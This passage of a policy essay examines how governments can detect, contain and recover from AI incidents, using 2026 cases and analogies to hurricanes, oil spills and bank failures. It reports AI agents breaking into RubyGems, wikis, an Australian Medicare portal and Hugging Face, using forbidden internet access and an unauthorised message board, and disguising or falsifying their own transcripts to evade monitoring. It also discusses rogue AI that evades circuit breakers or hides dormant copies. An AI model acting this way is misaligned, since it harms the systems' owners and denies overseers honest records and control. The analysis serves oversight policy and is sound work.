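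The other difference is that there may be much less time to harden systems against AI-powered attacks. Florida could wait decades for its old houses to disappear because hurricanes do not adapt to stronger roofs. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* reported that in June the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI-powered attacks were months, not years, away. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that more than 100 companies wrote in August of a "limited window" to strengthen defences.

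The window closes when other developers' models catch up, and downloadable models may do so in as little as three months. Anthropic and OpenAI have money, experts and full knowledge of the weaknesses, yet they may need almost seven months from their announcement to finish replacing their own cryptography, and most hospitals will need longer. The companies are also withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the lead is already gone.

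Most of this work falls outside an AI regulator's job. Cybersecurity agencies warn organisations about flaws, NIST's cryptographers write the standards, and health agencies prepare for outbreaks. An AI regulator can tell those agencies what the next models will be able to do, and if it tests models before release, it learns this earlier than they would. The value of the warning depends on how long defenders have to act on it, which in the United States and Britain is up to the developer. The EU's AI Office can restrict a model's release in Europe, so it could in principle insist on a head start for defenders, although that would not stop a release elsewhere.

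## Detection: whether the regulator learns of an incident in time

A regulator can limit the damage of an incident only if it finds out while there is still damage left to prevent. The most it can save is

**damage avoided = damage if nobody acts − damage already done when somebody acts**

Suppose an AI agent breaks into ten computers a day and would stop by itself after ten days, having reached 100. Stopping it after three days saves 70 computers, and stopping it after nine saves 10. If the total instead doubles every day, from 2 on the first day to 1,024 on the tenth, stopping the agent after three days leaves only 8 computers affected. Each day of delay doubles the damage, but stopping the agent on the ninth day would still prevent half of the total.

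Before anyone can act on an incident, someone has to notice it, work out whose agent is responsible and tell a person with the power to stop it, and each step takes time.

### What a better warning is worth

Hurricane forecasts can reduce the damage a hurricane does but not the chance that it arrives, and their effect is well measured. Molina and Rudik (2024), in *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*, studied every hurricane that made landfall in the United States between 2005 and 2022. They found that forecasts lead to spending on protection, and that damage is significantly higher when a forecast underestimates the hurricane.

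Hurricane forecasts improved after the federal government launched a programme to improve them. According to *The Value of Improving Hurricane Forecasts*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, the error in predicted wind speed fell from between 13 and 20 miles per hour before the programme to about 10 by 2013. Molina and Rudik estimate that improvements since 2007 have cut the total cost of hurricanes, including spending on protection, by 23 per cent. The saving averages $2 billion per hurricane, far more than the annual budget for all federal weather forecasting. An earlier version of the paper gave estimates of 19 per cent and $5 billion, so the percentage looks more reliable than the dollar figure.

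The programme's spending could improve warnings because anyone with a satellite can observe a hurricane. Seismographs and rain gauges likewise record earthquakes and floods whether or not anyone reports them, so Tol could count the events that killed nobody. No public instrument records what AI agents do. The developer's own logs contain the fullest record. A victim sees only what happens on its own computers, and a regulator usually sees neither the logs nor the activity on the victim's computers.

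Even the logs may be unreliable. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined OpenAI's records of the agents that broke into Hugging Face. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent disguised some of what it was doing, though only on a small scale.

### Four incidents in 2026

OpenAI's agents caused at least three incidents between May and July 2026, and probably a fourth. None of them killed anyone or came near California's threshold for a catastrophe, but they are the best available evidence of how long a government takes to learn of an AI incident.

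The probable case involves RubyGems, a public library of packages for the Ruby programming language. On 11 and 12 May, automated accounts submitted more than 2,000 packages. RubyGems staff closed new sign-ups on 12 May and reopened them on 16 May. Security companies were puzzled because the packages were collecting information that was already public on British council websites.

Three outside researchers, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), published the explanation on 11 September in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. They used the packages to trace the activity back to 5 May. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and the work closely resembled that of other agents that OpenAI had already acknowledged. The agents had also tried to steal users' access keys, but the researchers do not know whether they succeeded. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI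 agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI called the agents' tasks benign. This does not contradict the researchers' findings, since an agent can pursue a harmless task by harmful means. Kovacs (2026) confirmed in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* that OpenAI was still looking into the report on 15 September.

OpenAI had acknowledged the agents that were using disused public wikis. Kitts and colleagues date the first attempted edit they observed to 11 May. They and a fourth researcher made the matter public in early September. The known harm is slight, mainly unwanted edits to abandoned sites. But the programmer Simon Willison (2026), who was blogging about both cases by 12 September, asked how many more incidents remained undiscovered. He noted that OpenAI had reportedly never told RubyGems that its agents were responsible for the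 attack. Either the company could not find the attack in its own logs, or it knew and did not tell RubyGems.

The breach in Australia is the best documented, because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from them. Early on 19 June, Canberra time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the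 email arrived.

The agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records or personal information. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* on 24 September that the government had disclosed access to public and non-public files. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that the prime minister had complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the slow disclosure, and that three other government systems may have been affected. Four days later, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have handled its response better.

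There were warning signs weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admits that one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and some forbidden internet access, in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the board or understand its importance. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the board, of which roughly 700 joined the attack.

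Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal data and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the public models on its platform. Hugging Face had already contacted law enforcement, but it did not know which model had carried out the attack. On 19 July, activity on OpenAI's own network triggered an alarm there. OpenAI connected that activity to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, then told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

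These are the delays, counted from the first known activity:

| Incident | Until someone noticed | Until someone linked it to OpenAI | Until a government heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems | 7 days (RubyGems) | 129 days (outside researchers) | Unknown |
| Public wikis | Up to 116 days (outside researchers) | Up to 124 days (OpenAI confirmed it) | Unknown |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days (OpenAI) | Up to 54 days (OpenAI) | 83 days (OpenAI's email) |
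| Hugging Face | Up to 5 days (Hugging Face) | 9 days (OpenAI) | Up to 5 days (Hugging Face) |

The victims that noticed an attack did so within a week, but it took much longer to find out who was responsible. No government is known to have learned of an incident in time to limit it. The attack on Hugging Face wound down on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended, a week before OpenAI's alarm.

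Faster monitoring might have changed that. OpenAI calculates that its current system for reading models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company had such monitors in July but was not running them on these evaluations. OpenAI made this estimate itself, after studying the incident, so the estimate is probably optimistic about how well the monitors would detect an unfamiliar incident.

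A report that comes too late for one incident can still help with the next. OpenAI dates its agents' first unintended internet access to 26 May, which was 24 days before the Medicare breach and 46 days before the attack on Hugging Face. A regulator that heard about it then would have had time to ask what else the agents were doing. No one knows whether it would have understood a signal that OpenAI's own leaders missed.

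### What developers have to report

The AI laws in force that summer did not clearly require OpenAI to report any of the four incidents. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act tells developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
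- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A break-in that exposes some credentials would probably not qualify, unless it also exposed personal data in a way that broke fundamental-rights law. The Act also exempts most research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, and an unreleased model led the attack on Hugging Face. But companies that sign the voluntary code of practice accompanying the Act agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of becoming aware of it.

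California's SB 53 defines four categories of "critical safety incident", and only one can apply before anyone gets hurt. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless the deception happens in an evaluation designed to bring it out. Another category covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The remaining two, theft of or tampering with a model's weights and loss of control of a model, count only if they cause death or bodily injury.

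The Hugging Face agents came closest to the fourth category, since they got around OpenAI's controls and worked on falsifying their own transcripts, but they did this during a test of hacking skills. To determine whether it had to report the incident, OpenAI itself would have been the first to judge whether the test was designed to elicit deception, and then whether the risk of catastrophe had materially increased.

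Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident occurred. If the Medicare breach had been reportable and the clock had started on 12 August, California officials would have received a report by 27 August, 14 days before OpenAI's email to Services Australia, and New York officials by 15 August, 26 days before the email. Neither rule would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI documented the breach, because a deadline that starts at discovery gives a company no reason to search. The reports would also have gone to officials in Sacramento and New York, although the vulnerable computer was in Australia.

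In September, California's governor responded to the summer's events with *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), whose preamble mentions AI agents working, sometimes together, to defeat their developers' security. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported that the order tells agencies to draft new safety rules and revives the "kill switch" from the bill the governor vetoed in 2024. In November the state published next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight. An executive order can direct agencies, but only the legislature can rewrite SB 53's definition of an incident.

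A bill in Congress has a similar gap. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act, which two representatives introduced on 23 July. Developers would have to report five kinds of event:

- an event that kills at least ten people;
- damage of $100 million;
- interference with an order to shut a model down;
- a model concealing from its monitors what it can do or has done;
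- a loss of control.

That list reaches further into near misses than California's. But the duty applies only outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the Hugging Face attack happened during structured testing. The bill's sponsors cite that attack as an example of the danger, yet their reporting rule would probably not have covered it. (The draft is dated 13 July, before the public knew of the attack.)

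### The case for and against wider reporting

The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, has proposed covering near misses, attaching the duties to the developer, and giving authorities powers to investigate. Each change would close a gap that the 2026 incidents exposed.

If near misses were reportable, the regulator could have learned of May's forbidden internet access before any outsider suffered a break-in. A reporting duty on the developer would cover its agents wherever they run, including in internal tests of models that the public never sees. It would also avoid arguments about whether a model was on the market.

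METR's work at OpenAI shows why investigative powers matter. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days on the company's premises. OpenAI invited them, chose the dates they could examine and could redact anything non-public. Their scope excluded how the company had detected and investigated the incident, so they could not examine why the warnings in May had led to no action. METR praised OpenAI's openness and reported no important redactions beyond those it marked. It also acknowledged considering, while drafting, whether its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. A public body with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about that.

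METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these would examine which training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so it would mostly help with later incidents. METR suggests narrower investigations that could establish the basic facts sooner.

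Wide reporting can also bury serious incidents among minor ones. Suppose a developer's agents make a billion runs a year and one run in 100,000 breaks a rule. A duty to report every violation would produce 10,000 reports a year, or about 27 a day. If ten of them were serious, an official reading at random would read about a thousand reports, on average, for each serious one. Services Australia took a day and a half to notice one important email in a public inbox. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues count how incident reports are sorted among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk. They also think the state will need to make sure it hears enough about serious incidents.

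Public reports can also reveal security flaws and developers' commercial secrets. Willison notes that the flaw the agents tried to exploit at RubyGems went unpatched for more than two months, so a detailed public report in May could have told criminals about it. OpenAI let METR publish only thirty verbatim excerpts of its models' reasoning. Both concerns are good reasons to keep the first report confidential, but weak reasons to withhold it from the regulator and the victim.

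The worry that a reporting duty punishes companies for looking for incidents is harder to answer. OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach because it searched its old records, and the discovery led to a diplomatic row and a public apology. A rival that never searched would have had nothing to report. Wider reporting therefore needs a matching duty to monitor, because otherwise the most careful developers will appear the most dangerous.

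Much of the flow of unimportant reports would stop if the duty to report depended on what the agent did rather than on the harm that followed. Unauthorised entry to someone else's computer would be a fairly clear trigger. It would have covered the Medicare and Hugging Face break-ins but not ordinary mistakes inside a developer's own test environment. It would also have missed the message board in May until the agents left OpenAI's systems, so the duty would still need to cover a short list of internal warning signs.

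### Money without access

According to the Medicare documents, 92 days passed between the breach and the news reaching the prime minister's office. The first 54 passed before OpenAI is known to have documented the breach, and another 29 before it sent the email. The remaining nine passed inside the Australian government. A bigger budget for staff there could have shortened only those nine days.

Money could also have helped by paying for monitoring of the portal, which was the government's own. Hugging Face noticed its intruders within days by using AI to sift its security alerts. The British institute's security team caught its own test incident in three days by spotting unusual traffic. With similar monitoring, Services Australia might have noticed the agent in June without OpenAI's help. A government can fund monitoring at hospitals, utilities and its own agencies without new powers over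 developers.

Some evidence is also public. Kitts and colleagues traced the RubyGems attack from packages that anyone could download, and a small government team could do such work routinely. But this depends on the agents leaving public traces and on someone recognising them. Victims' evidence is limited too. On 16 July, Hugging Face knew a great deal about what the intruders had done but not who was running them. Only OpenAI could establish that quickly or check whether the same agents were attacking anyone else.

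Access alone is not enough either. OpenAI had complete access to its own records and still needed up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach. METR's team received about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. The work used an estimated $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. Computing for 25 such investigations would use up the American centre's entire $10 million budget, leaving nothing for staff.

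For a regulator without legal access, extra money mainly helps it handle developers' voluntary disclosures faster and monitor public evidence of incidents better. The EU's AI Office can already demand documents from developers, so more investigators there could find incidents that companies have missed or kept quiet about, provided that something prompts them to ask.

### Better detection makes the record look worse

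A regulator that gets better at finding incidents will change the statistics even if nothing else changes. Suppose there are 90 minor AI incidents every year, costing $100,000 each, and ten major ones, costing $20 million each. A weak regulator hears about nine of the minor incidents and eight of the major ones. A strong regulator hears about 72 of the minor incidents and all ten major ones.

| | Recorded incidents | Recorded damage | Average damage | Recorded incidents above $10 million |
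|---|---|---|---|---|
| What really happened | 100 | $209.0 million | $2.1 million | 10 |
| Weak regulator | 17 | $160.9 million | $9.5 million | 8 |
| Strong regulator | 82 | $207.2 million | $2.5 million | 10 |

If the strong regulator replaces the weak one, recorded incidents rise almost fivefold and their average severity falls by nearly three-quarters, even though the same incidents happen. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the new regulator had made AI more dangerous or incidents milder. California's workplace inspectors have to allow for the same problem when they order firms to improve their injury logs.

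In the example of the hundred floods, preventing small floods raised the average severity of the rest, but finding small incidents lowers the average severity of those on record. If a regulator does both, average recorded severity could rise, fall or stay the same, whatever happens to the true risk.

Charting incidents by disclosure date can also mislead. The public learned in September that OpenAI's agents were behind three of the four incidents in 2026, so the chart would show a sudden wave that month, even though the agents' activity had begun in May and June. The average time to discovery is also a poor measure. OpenAI found the Medicare breach after 54 days, which made its average worse than if it had never found the breach, because the average counts only discovered incidents.

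Counting only large incidents reduces the distortion, since victims of a $20 million loss tend to notice it. In the table, the count of incidents above $10 million rises only from eight to ten. But large incidents are rare, so a regulator that relies on them will wait years for an answer. It may also miss serious harm, because an agent can steal information without the victim noticing.

Another method is to compare two independent searches, as biologists do when they estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose a developer's review of its logs finds 20 incidents, outside researchers find 10, and 5 are on both lists. The developer found half of the outsiders' incidents. If it found half of all incidents, the true total is

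**20 × 10 ÷ 5 = 40**

Together, the two searches found 25 different incidents, which leaves about 15 that nobody has found. This estimate is likely to be too low, because both searches find incidents with obvious traces more easily, which inflates the overlap. A regulator could repeat the exercise every year with the same methods to see whether the estimated total was rising. It would need the developer's full list, including incidents the developer had judged too minor to report.

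## Containment: stopping an incident after it has begun

An alert starts a race between the incident and the people trying to stop it. If the incident doubles at a steady rate, its size when they stop it is

**final size = size at the alert × 2^(response time ÷ doubling time)**

An incident that doubles every six hours doubles four times in a day, so a one-day delay makes it 16 times larger and a two-day delay makes it 256 times larger. The six-hour figure is invented, but for any doubling time, the growth depends only on the ratio of the delay to the doubling time. Hardening that slows the doubling to every 12 hours therefore helps as much as halving the delay.

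The responders also need enough capacity. Suppose they can disconnect 1,000 infected computers every six hours, while the number of infected computers doubles in that time. If they start with 900, the number falls to 800, 600, 200 and then zero within a day. If they start with 1,100, it rises to 1,200, 1,400, 1,800 and 2,600, and they cannot catch up unless the incident slows down by itself. A team twice as large could contain an incident of fewer than 2,000 computers, but an incident grows from 1,000 to 2,000 in six hours, so doubling the staff gives responders only six more hours to begin.

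Most regulators of hazardous industries put prevention first. Offshore drilling and banking each added serious containment only after a disaster.

### A well that flowed for 87 days

On 20 April 2010 BP's Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. *Stopping the Spill*, a draft staff paper from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, reports that neither the industry nor the government was ready for a deepwater blowout. The last safeguard was the blowout preventer, a 53-foot stack of valves and cutting devices on the sea floor. When it failed, the only tested remedy was to drill a relief well, which BP expected to take about 100 days.

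BP had to invent other methods during the emergency. It had enough money, but poor records delayed the work. Engineers spent nearly ten days trying to close the wrong device in the blowout preventer because the rig's owner had rearranged the plumbing without properly recording the change.

The regulator had at most five people in Houston to oversee all this. One of them worked more than 80 hours a week and still missed over half of the engineering meetings he was supposed to attend. Senior officials asked two employees what they would do if the government took over the operation, and both said they would hire a major oil company.

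The government's solution did not require it to become an oil company. A 2010 notice made drilling permits conditional on operators showing that they had access to capping and containment equipment, as BSEE, the federal offshore safety agency, later explained. Operators must also keep equipment unique to containment available for inspection at all times, under the rule reproduced in FindLaw's *What are the source control, containment, and collocated equipment requirements?*

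The evidence that this reduces severity comes from a drill. The Maritime Executive's *BSEE Completes Deepwater Containment Capping Stack Drill* reported that a crew fitted a cap to a simulated wellhead, under about 7,000 feet of water, in just under five days. If Macondo had flowed at a constant rate and a cap had stopped it after five days instead of 87, the spill would have been about 94 per cent smaller (1 − 5/87). That is a best case, because the simulated well was not gushing oil and BP had feared that closing the real one would force oil sideways into the rock. The drill shows that the industry can respond faster, but it doesn't show that spills have become smaller.

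An AI regulator could copy the permit condition at little cost. It could require each developer to show that, within a set time such as an hour, it can stop every copy of a model it runs, and to rehearse this in front of inspectors. The developer would pay for the equipment, and the regulator would need only enough expertise to judge the rehearsal. California's vetoed SB 1047 included a similar shutdown requirement.

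### Winding down a failing bank

Before 2008, most countries had rules to keep banks solvent but no good way to close a large one that failed. Governments had to choose between a bailout and an ordinary bankruptcy, which could spread panic to other banks. After the crisis, many gave their authorities "resolution" powers. Over a weekend, officials can remove a bank's managers, transfer its deposits to a healthy bank and impose losses on its shareholders and creditors. The largest banks must also plan for their own failure.

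The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the major economies, found in 2021 that these reforms had made big banks more resilient and easier to wind down, though obstacles remained. The reforms also required banks to hold more capital, which makes failure less likely, so fewer banking crises would not by themselves show that containment works. No authority had yet used the new process on one of the world's largest banks.

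Officials have since used these powers on one large failing bank but not on a much larger one. In 2017 European authorities closed Banco Popular, a Spanish bank, overnight and sold it to a rival for one euro. In 2023, when Credit Suisse was failing, the Swiss government arranged a takeover backed by state guarantees instead of using its resolution plan. Officials may hesitate most to use an emergency power on the firms that are big enough to need it. They would face the same problem with an AI model on which thousands of hospitals and banks depend.

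### Plans for an AI emergency

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), one of the earliest plans for AI emergencies, examines how the American government would handle three scenarios: an AI system that escapes control, the theft of a powerful model's weights, and biological weapons designed with a downloadable model. In the first scenario, it recommends that the government halt the system's development, secure its weights and bring together experts within 48 hours.

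Wasil and colleagues found that the government could fail at any of three stages. It might not hear of the threat in time. A junior official who did hear might not know whom to tell, or might tell someone who did not see why it mattered. Senior officials might have no plan. The researchers recommend an emergency preparedness office, a hotline with trained staff, written plans with agreed triggers, and regular drills. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, still finds no federal plan for what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

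In October 2025 Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, argued that governments urgently need plans for responding to a loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes their paper as an initial outline that concentrates on the institutions a government would need. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise on a loss-of-control crisis, in which participants acted as the National Security Council's most senior committee and recommended a response.

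The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, reported in September 2025 that the British government lacked the legal powers to intervene in an AI crisis. According to Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, the think tank proposes that ministers be able to demand information from AI companies, direct what they do and, if necessary, restrict access to their models during an emergency. It also proposes that leading companies take part in regular tests of the country's readiness.

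Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency would then coordinate emergency containment if needed. An incident that doubles every six hours would grow 16-fold in 24 hours. Under New York's 72-hour limit it would grow about 4,000-fold, and under California's ordinary 15-day limit it would have infected every computer it could long before the deadline. Ortega's plan covers only models that the public can already use, so it would have missed the attack on Hugging Face.

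Someone also has to decide when an emergency has begun. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) drew up eight criteria and applied them to ten incidents and variations on those incidents. Five incidents qualified for an international response and two for an alert. Three qualified for neither, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. The sample is small, and the same team designed and tested the criteria, so the results cannot show how often the criteria would miss a real emergency.

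Gomez and colleagues' criticism of existing laws is more useful. Most of the triggers in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require confirmed harm, which may come too late to contain a fast incident. Gomez and colleagues prefer the approach of the World Health Organization, which requires countries to report even one case of smallpox. They would treat AI help with weapons of mass destruction, the theft of model weights and a developer's loss of control the same way. They would also assess small incidents with a common cause together, which might have drawn attention to OpenAI's agents in 2026, whose individual break-ins did little damage.

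China already has a national emergency system that can cover AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) explains that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese law divides emergency work into four phases: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and recovery. Guidelines from September 2025 apply these phases to generative AI, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity.

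Zhang and colleagues concentrate on the first two phases. They compare their proposals to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, and note that China's current rules mainly target harmful content and security problems, not catastrophes. China has procedures and clear lines of responsibility, but nobody has tested whether they would contain an AI catastrophe.

### A pilot study of 13 capabilities

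These plans are mostly based on what one type of crisis would require. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, August 2026) tries to identify government capabilities that would be useful across many different crises.

They first built a library of nearly 30 scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Within each class they varied features such as whether anyone intended the harm and whether a few people or many had the AI system. They then listed 65 capabilities, each an action a government can take on a target, such as cutting off a model already in use.

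For each pairing of a capability with a scenario, they asked:

- whether the scenario creates a need for the capability;
- whether a competent government could use it in time without specific preparation;
- whether the response would fail without it;
- how much it would change the outcome, on a three-point scale;
- how much harm using it would do to others, also on a three-point scale.

They have rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities so far. The table gives the share of pairings in which the scenario required a capability that a government could not improvise.

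| Type of crisis | Needed but impossible to improvise |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | 62% |
| Concentration of power | 57% |
| Biological attack | 38% |
| Cyberattack | 36% |

Existing institutions could do more to contain biological attacks and cyberattacks than to contain an AI system that its developer no longer controls. A health agency can respond to an outbreak without knowing whether AI helped cause it, but no comparable agency has experience recapturing an AI system.

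The loss-of-control scenarios were also the most demanding. In the worst one, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable, meaning that the response would fail if any one were missing. Biological scenarios had few such capabilities. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a government with only some of the required capabilities "may effectively hold nothing".

The ranking of capabilities depended on what counted as useful. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules tested. Such coordination is useful in almost every crisis, but it rarely stops one unless somebody can also cut off the models in use. When the count included only capabilities that could change the course of a crisis without severe side effects, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, while cutting off models in use qualified in 32 per cent.

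All these numbers are very tentative. The research team assigned the ratings itself, with at most two for each capability, and calls the collection "arguably underpowered and limited". Where no state has used a capability, the ratings are informed guesses. The ratings also describe what a generic, competent government would need rather than what any real government has. The figure of 12 is the maximum across the scenarios, and the number of indispensable capabilities varied as much within a class as between classes. But some of the 52 unrated capabilities may also be indispensable, so the true requirement could be higher.

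### Is partial capacity worth anything?

If Mengesha and colleagues are right, containing an AI system is quite unlike protecting people from a cyclone. A town that builds shelters for 500 people each can protect another 500 with every shelter it adds. A response that needs 12 capabilities is more like a chain. If each one works 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all of them work is

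**0.9^12 ≈ 0.28**

At 99 per cent each, the chance rises to 89 per cent. If one capability is missing, the chance is zero, however good the other 11 are.

The contrast with disasters is overstated, however, because shelters also depend on other measures. A shelter saves nobody if people get no warning or have no road to reach it. The United Nations group's caution that one broken link can disable a whole early warning system applies to floods as much as to AI.

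The all-or-nothing result also comes partly from the method. The raters had to answer yes or no when asked whether the response would fail without a capability, so they could not record a partial success. But a government that cannot stop an incident may still slow it down. If it can lengthen the doubling time from six hours to 12, the incident grows fourfold in a day instead of 16-fold, which gives hospitals time to disconnect their equipment.

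Partial containment capacity is therefore probably valuable in most incidents, but much less so against an AI system that is actively resisting. Such a system can look for gaps in the regulator's capabilities, and any part of it that survives can start growing again.

A regulator with limited money should use drills to find the weakest capability in the chain before it spends more on the strongest. If 11 capabilities work 90 per cent of the time and the twelfth works half the time, the whole response has about a 16 per cent chance of success. Perfecting the twelfth doubles that to 31 per cent, while perfecting one of the others raises it only to 17 per cent. Mengesha and colleagues also suggest two steps that would cost little: naming a lead institution for each type of crisis, and checking existing contacts with developers, suppliers and foreign regulators before anyone needs them.

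### What a government cannot switch off

Containment is easiest when the organisation that runs a model wants to stop it. The British institute ended all its test runs within an hour of its security team's alert in July 2026, because it controlled the computers. Nobody can do this for a model whose weights have spread. Wasil and colleagues write that a government cannot "unrelease" the weights, and that every holder of a copy would have to cooperate. For both stolen and downloadable models, they recommend focusing on prevention.

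The remaining options are poor. Vermeer, at RAND, concluded that existing technical tools were unlikely to be reliable or effective at stopping a rogue AI that had spread around the world. One option is to use a specialised AI to hunt down the rogue system, but this is speculative, and the specialised AI might itself escape control. The others, according to Gruetzemacher, are shutting down the internet and using high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, which would disable electronics over a huge area.

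Even a model with a single owner may run on computers in another country. Australia could take its Medicare portal offline, but it had no way to stop the OpenAI agent that had broken in. Mengesha and colleagues note that cutting off computing power is easier for the country where the computers are. Even the United States may not know which computers to cut off, since according to The Future Society no American agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them.

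International agreements could help, but a fast incident leaves no time to negotiate one. Chatham House (2026), a British foreign-policy institute, recommends drafting agreements in advance so that governments can adopt them quickly when a crisis creates the political will. It also proposes diplomatic back-channels like the Cold War telephone hotlines, but neither measure would force an unwilling country to switch anything off.

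Even within one country, AI agents can act faster than officials can meet, so Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, automatic controls that stop a system first and let people investigate afterwards. Stock exchanges already use such controls to halt trading, and nuclear plants use them to shut down reactors. Circuit breakers suit accidents, such as agents competing for computing power until they exhaust it, because disconnecting the agents from each other ends the problem.

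They are less suitable for a system that tries to avoid control, because it can learn what trips them. For such systems, Gruetzemacher proposes a planned series of escalating measures that people authorise one at a time. He also distinguishes containing a threat from removing it. If a rogue system has hidden dormant copies of itself, lifting the restrictions too early restarts the incident. The Deepwater Horizon response had a milder version of this problem. Three days after the explosion, the Coast Guard's commander said that the blowout preventer appeared to have stopped the oil, but by that afternoon underwater vehicles had found a leak.

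### The harm that emergency powers can do

Stopping an incident causes damage of its own, and the stronger measures cause more. Gruetzemacher sorts them into three classes by the severity of the incident:

| Class | For an AI system that resists | For an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating the system | Automatic kill switches, human checkpoints |
| 1 | Shutting down networks, denying access to computing | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing up national networks |
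| 2 | Shutting down power and production | Shutdowns across several countries |

A long power cut could kill far more people than most of the incidents it was meant to stop. Gruetzemacher would accept catastrophic side effects only to prevent an existential disaster. In smaller cases, officials have to weigh an uncertain threat against a certain cost. If a shutdown would cost $4 billion and has a 10 per cent chance of preventing $100 billion of damage, it prevents $10 billion on average and they should order it, but if the chance is 3 per cent, the average falls to $3 billion and they should not. Waiting for better evidence also increases the damage, because the incident keeps growing.

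Hardening makes this decision easier. If hospitals have backup power and can work for a few days without AI, a shutdown does less harm, so officials can justify acting earlier and on weaker evidence.

Governments could also abuse these powers. A government that can order a dangerous model offline could just as easily disable a critic's favourite tool or punish a company that had offended the president. The pilot study does not show how serious this risk is, because its raters asked when a "good-faith government" would use each capability. In some of the scenarios about concentration of power, a government acting in bad faith may be the threat. Wasil and colleagues suggest that the United States would probably nationalise development of the most dangerous systems after a near loss of control, which would put those systems in the hands of whoever was in office.

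A regulator could be allowed to order a developer to stop a named model for 72 hours, with a judge's approval required for any extension. This is the least dangerous power to grant and the most likely to work. It would cover incidents in which the developer still controls its model, and it would give a government little scope to keep a rival or a critic offline. Powers over electricity and national networks are much riskier, and there is a good case for leaving them under existing emergency laws instead of giving them to an AI regulator.

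## Compensation and recovery: what public money can repair

After an incident, people have to replace what it destroyed and manage without those things in the meantime. A state's ability to raise taxes matters more for funding this recovery than for running an AI regulator, because a well-equipped regulator might cost $100 million a year, whereas recovery from a catastrophe can cost many billions.

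### How money lowers the final cost

A payment to a victim does not undo any damage. It moves the loss to an insurer, a lender or the taxpayer, and it lowers the total mainly by speeding up recovery:

**final cost = initial damage + income lost per month × months until recovery**

Suppose a flood destroys a $10 million factory that earned $1 million a month. An insured owner who rebuilds in six months loses $16 million in all, before any insurance payment. An owner who has to save up first and takes two years to rebuild loses $34 million from the same damage.

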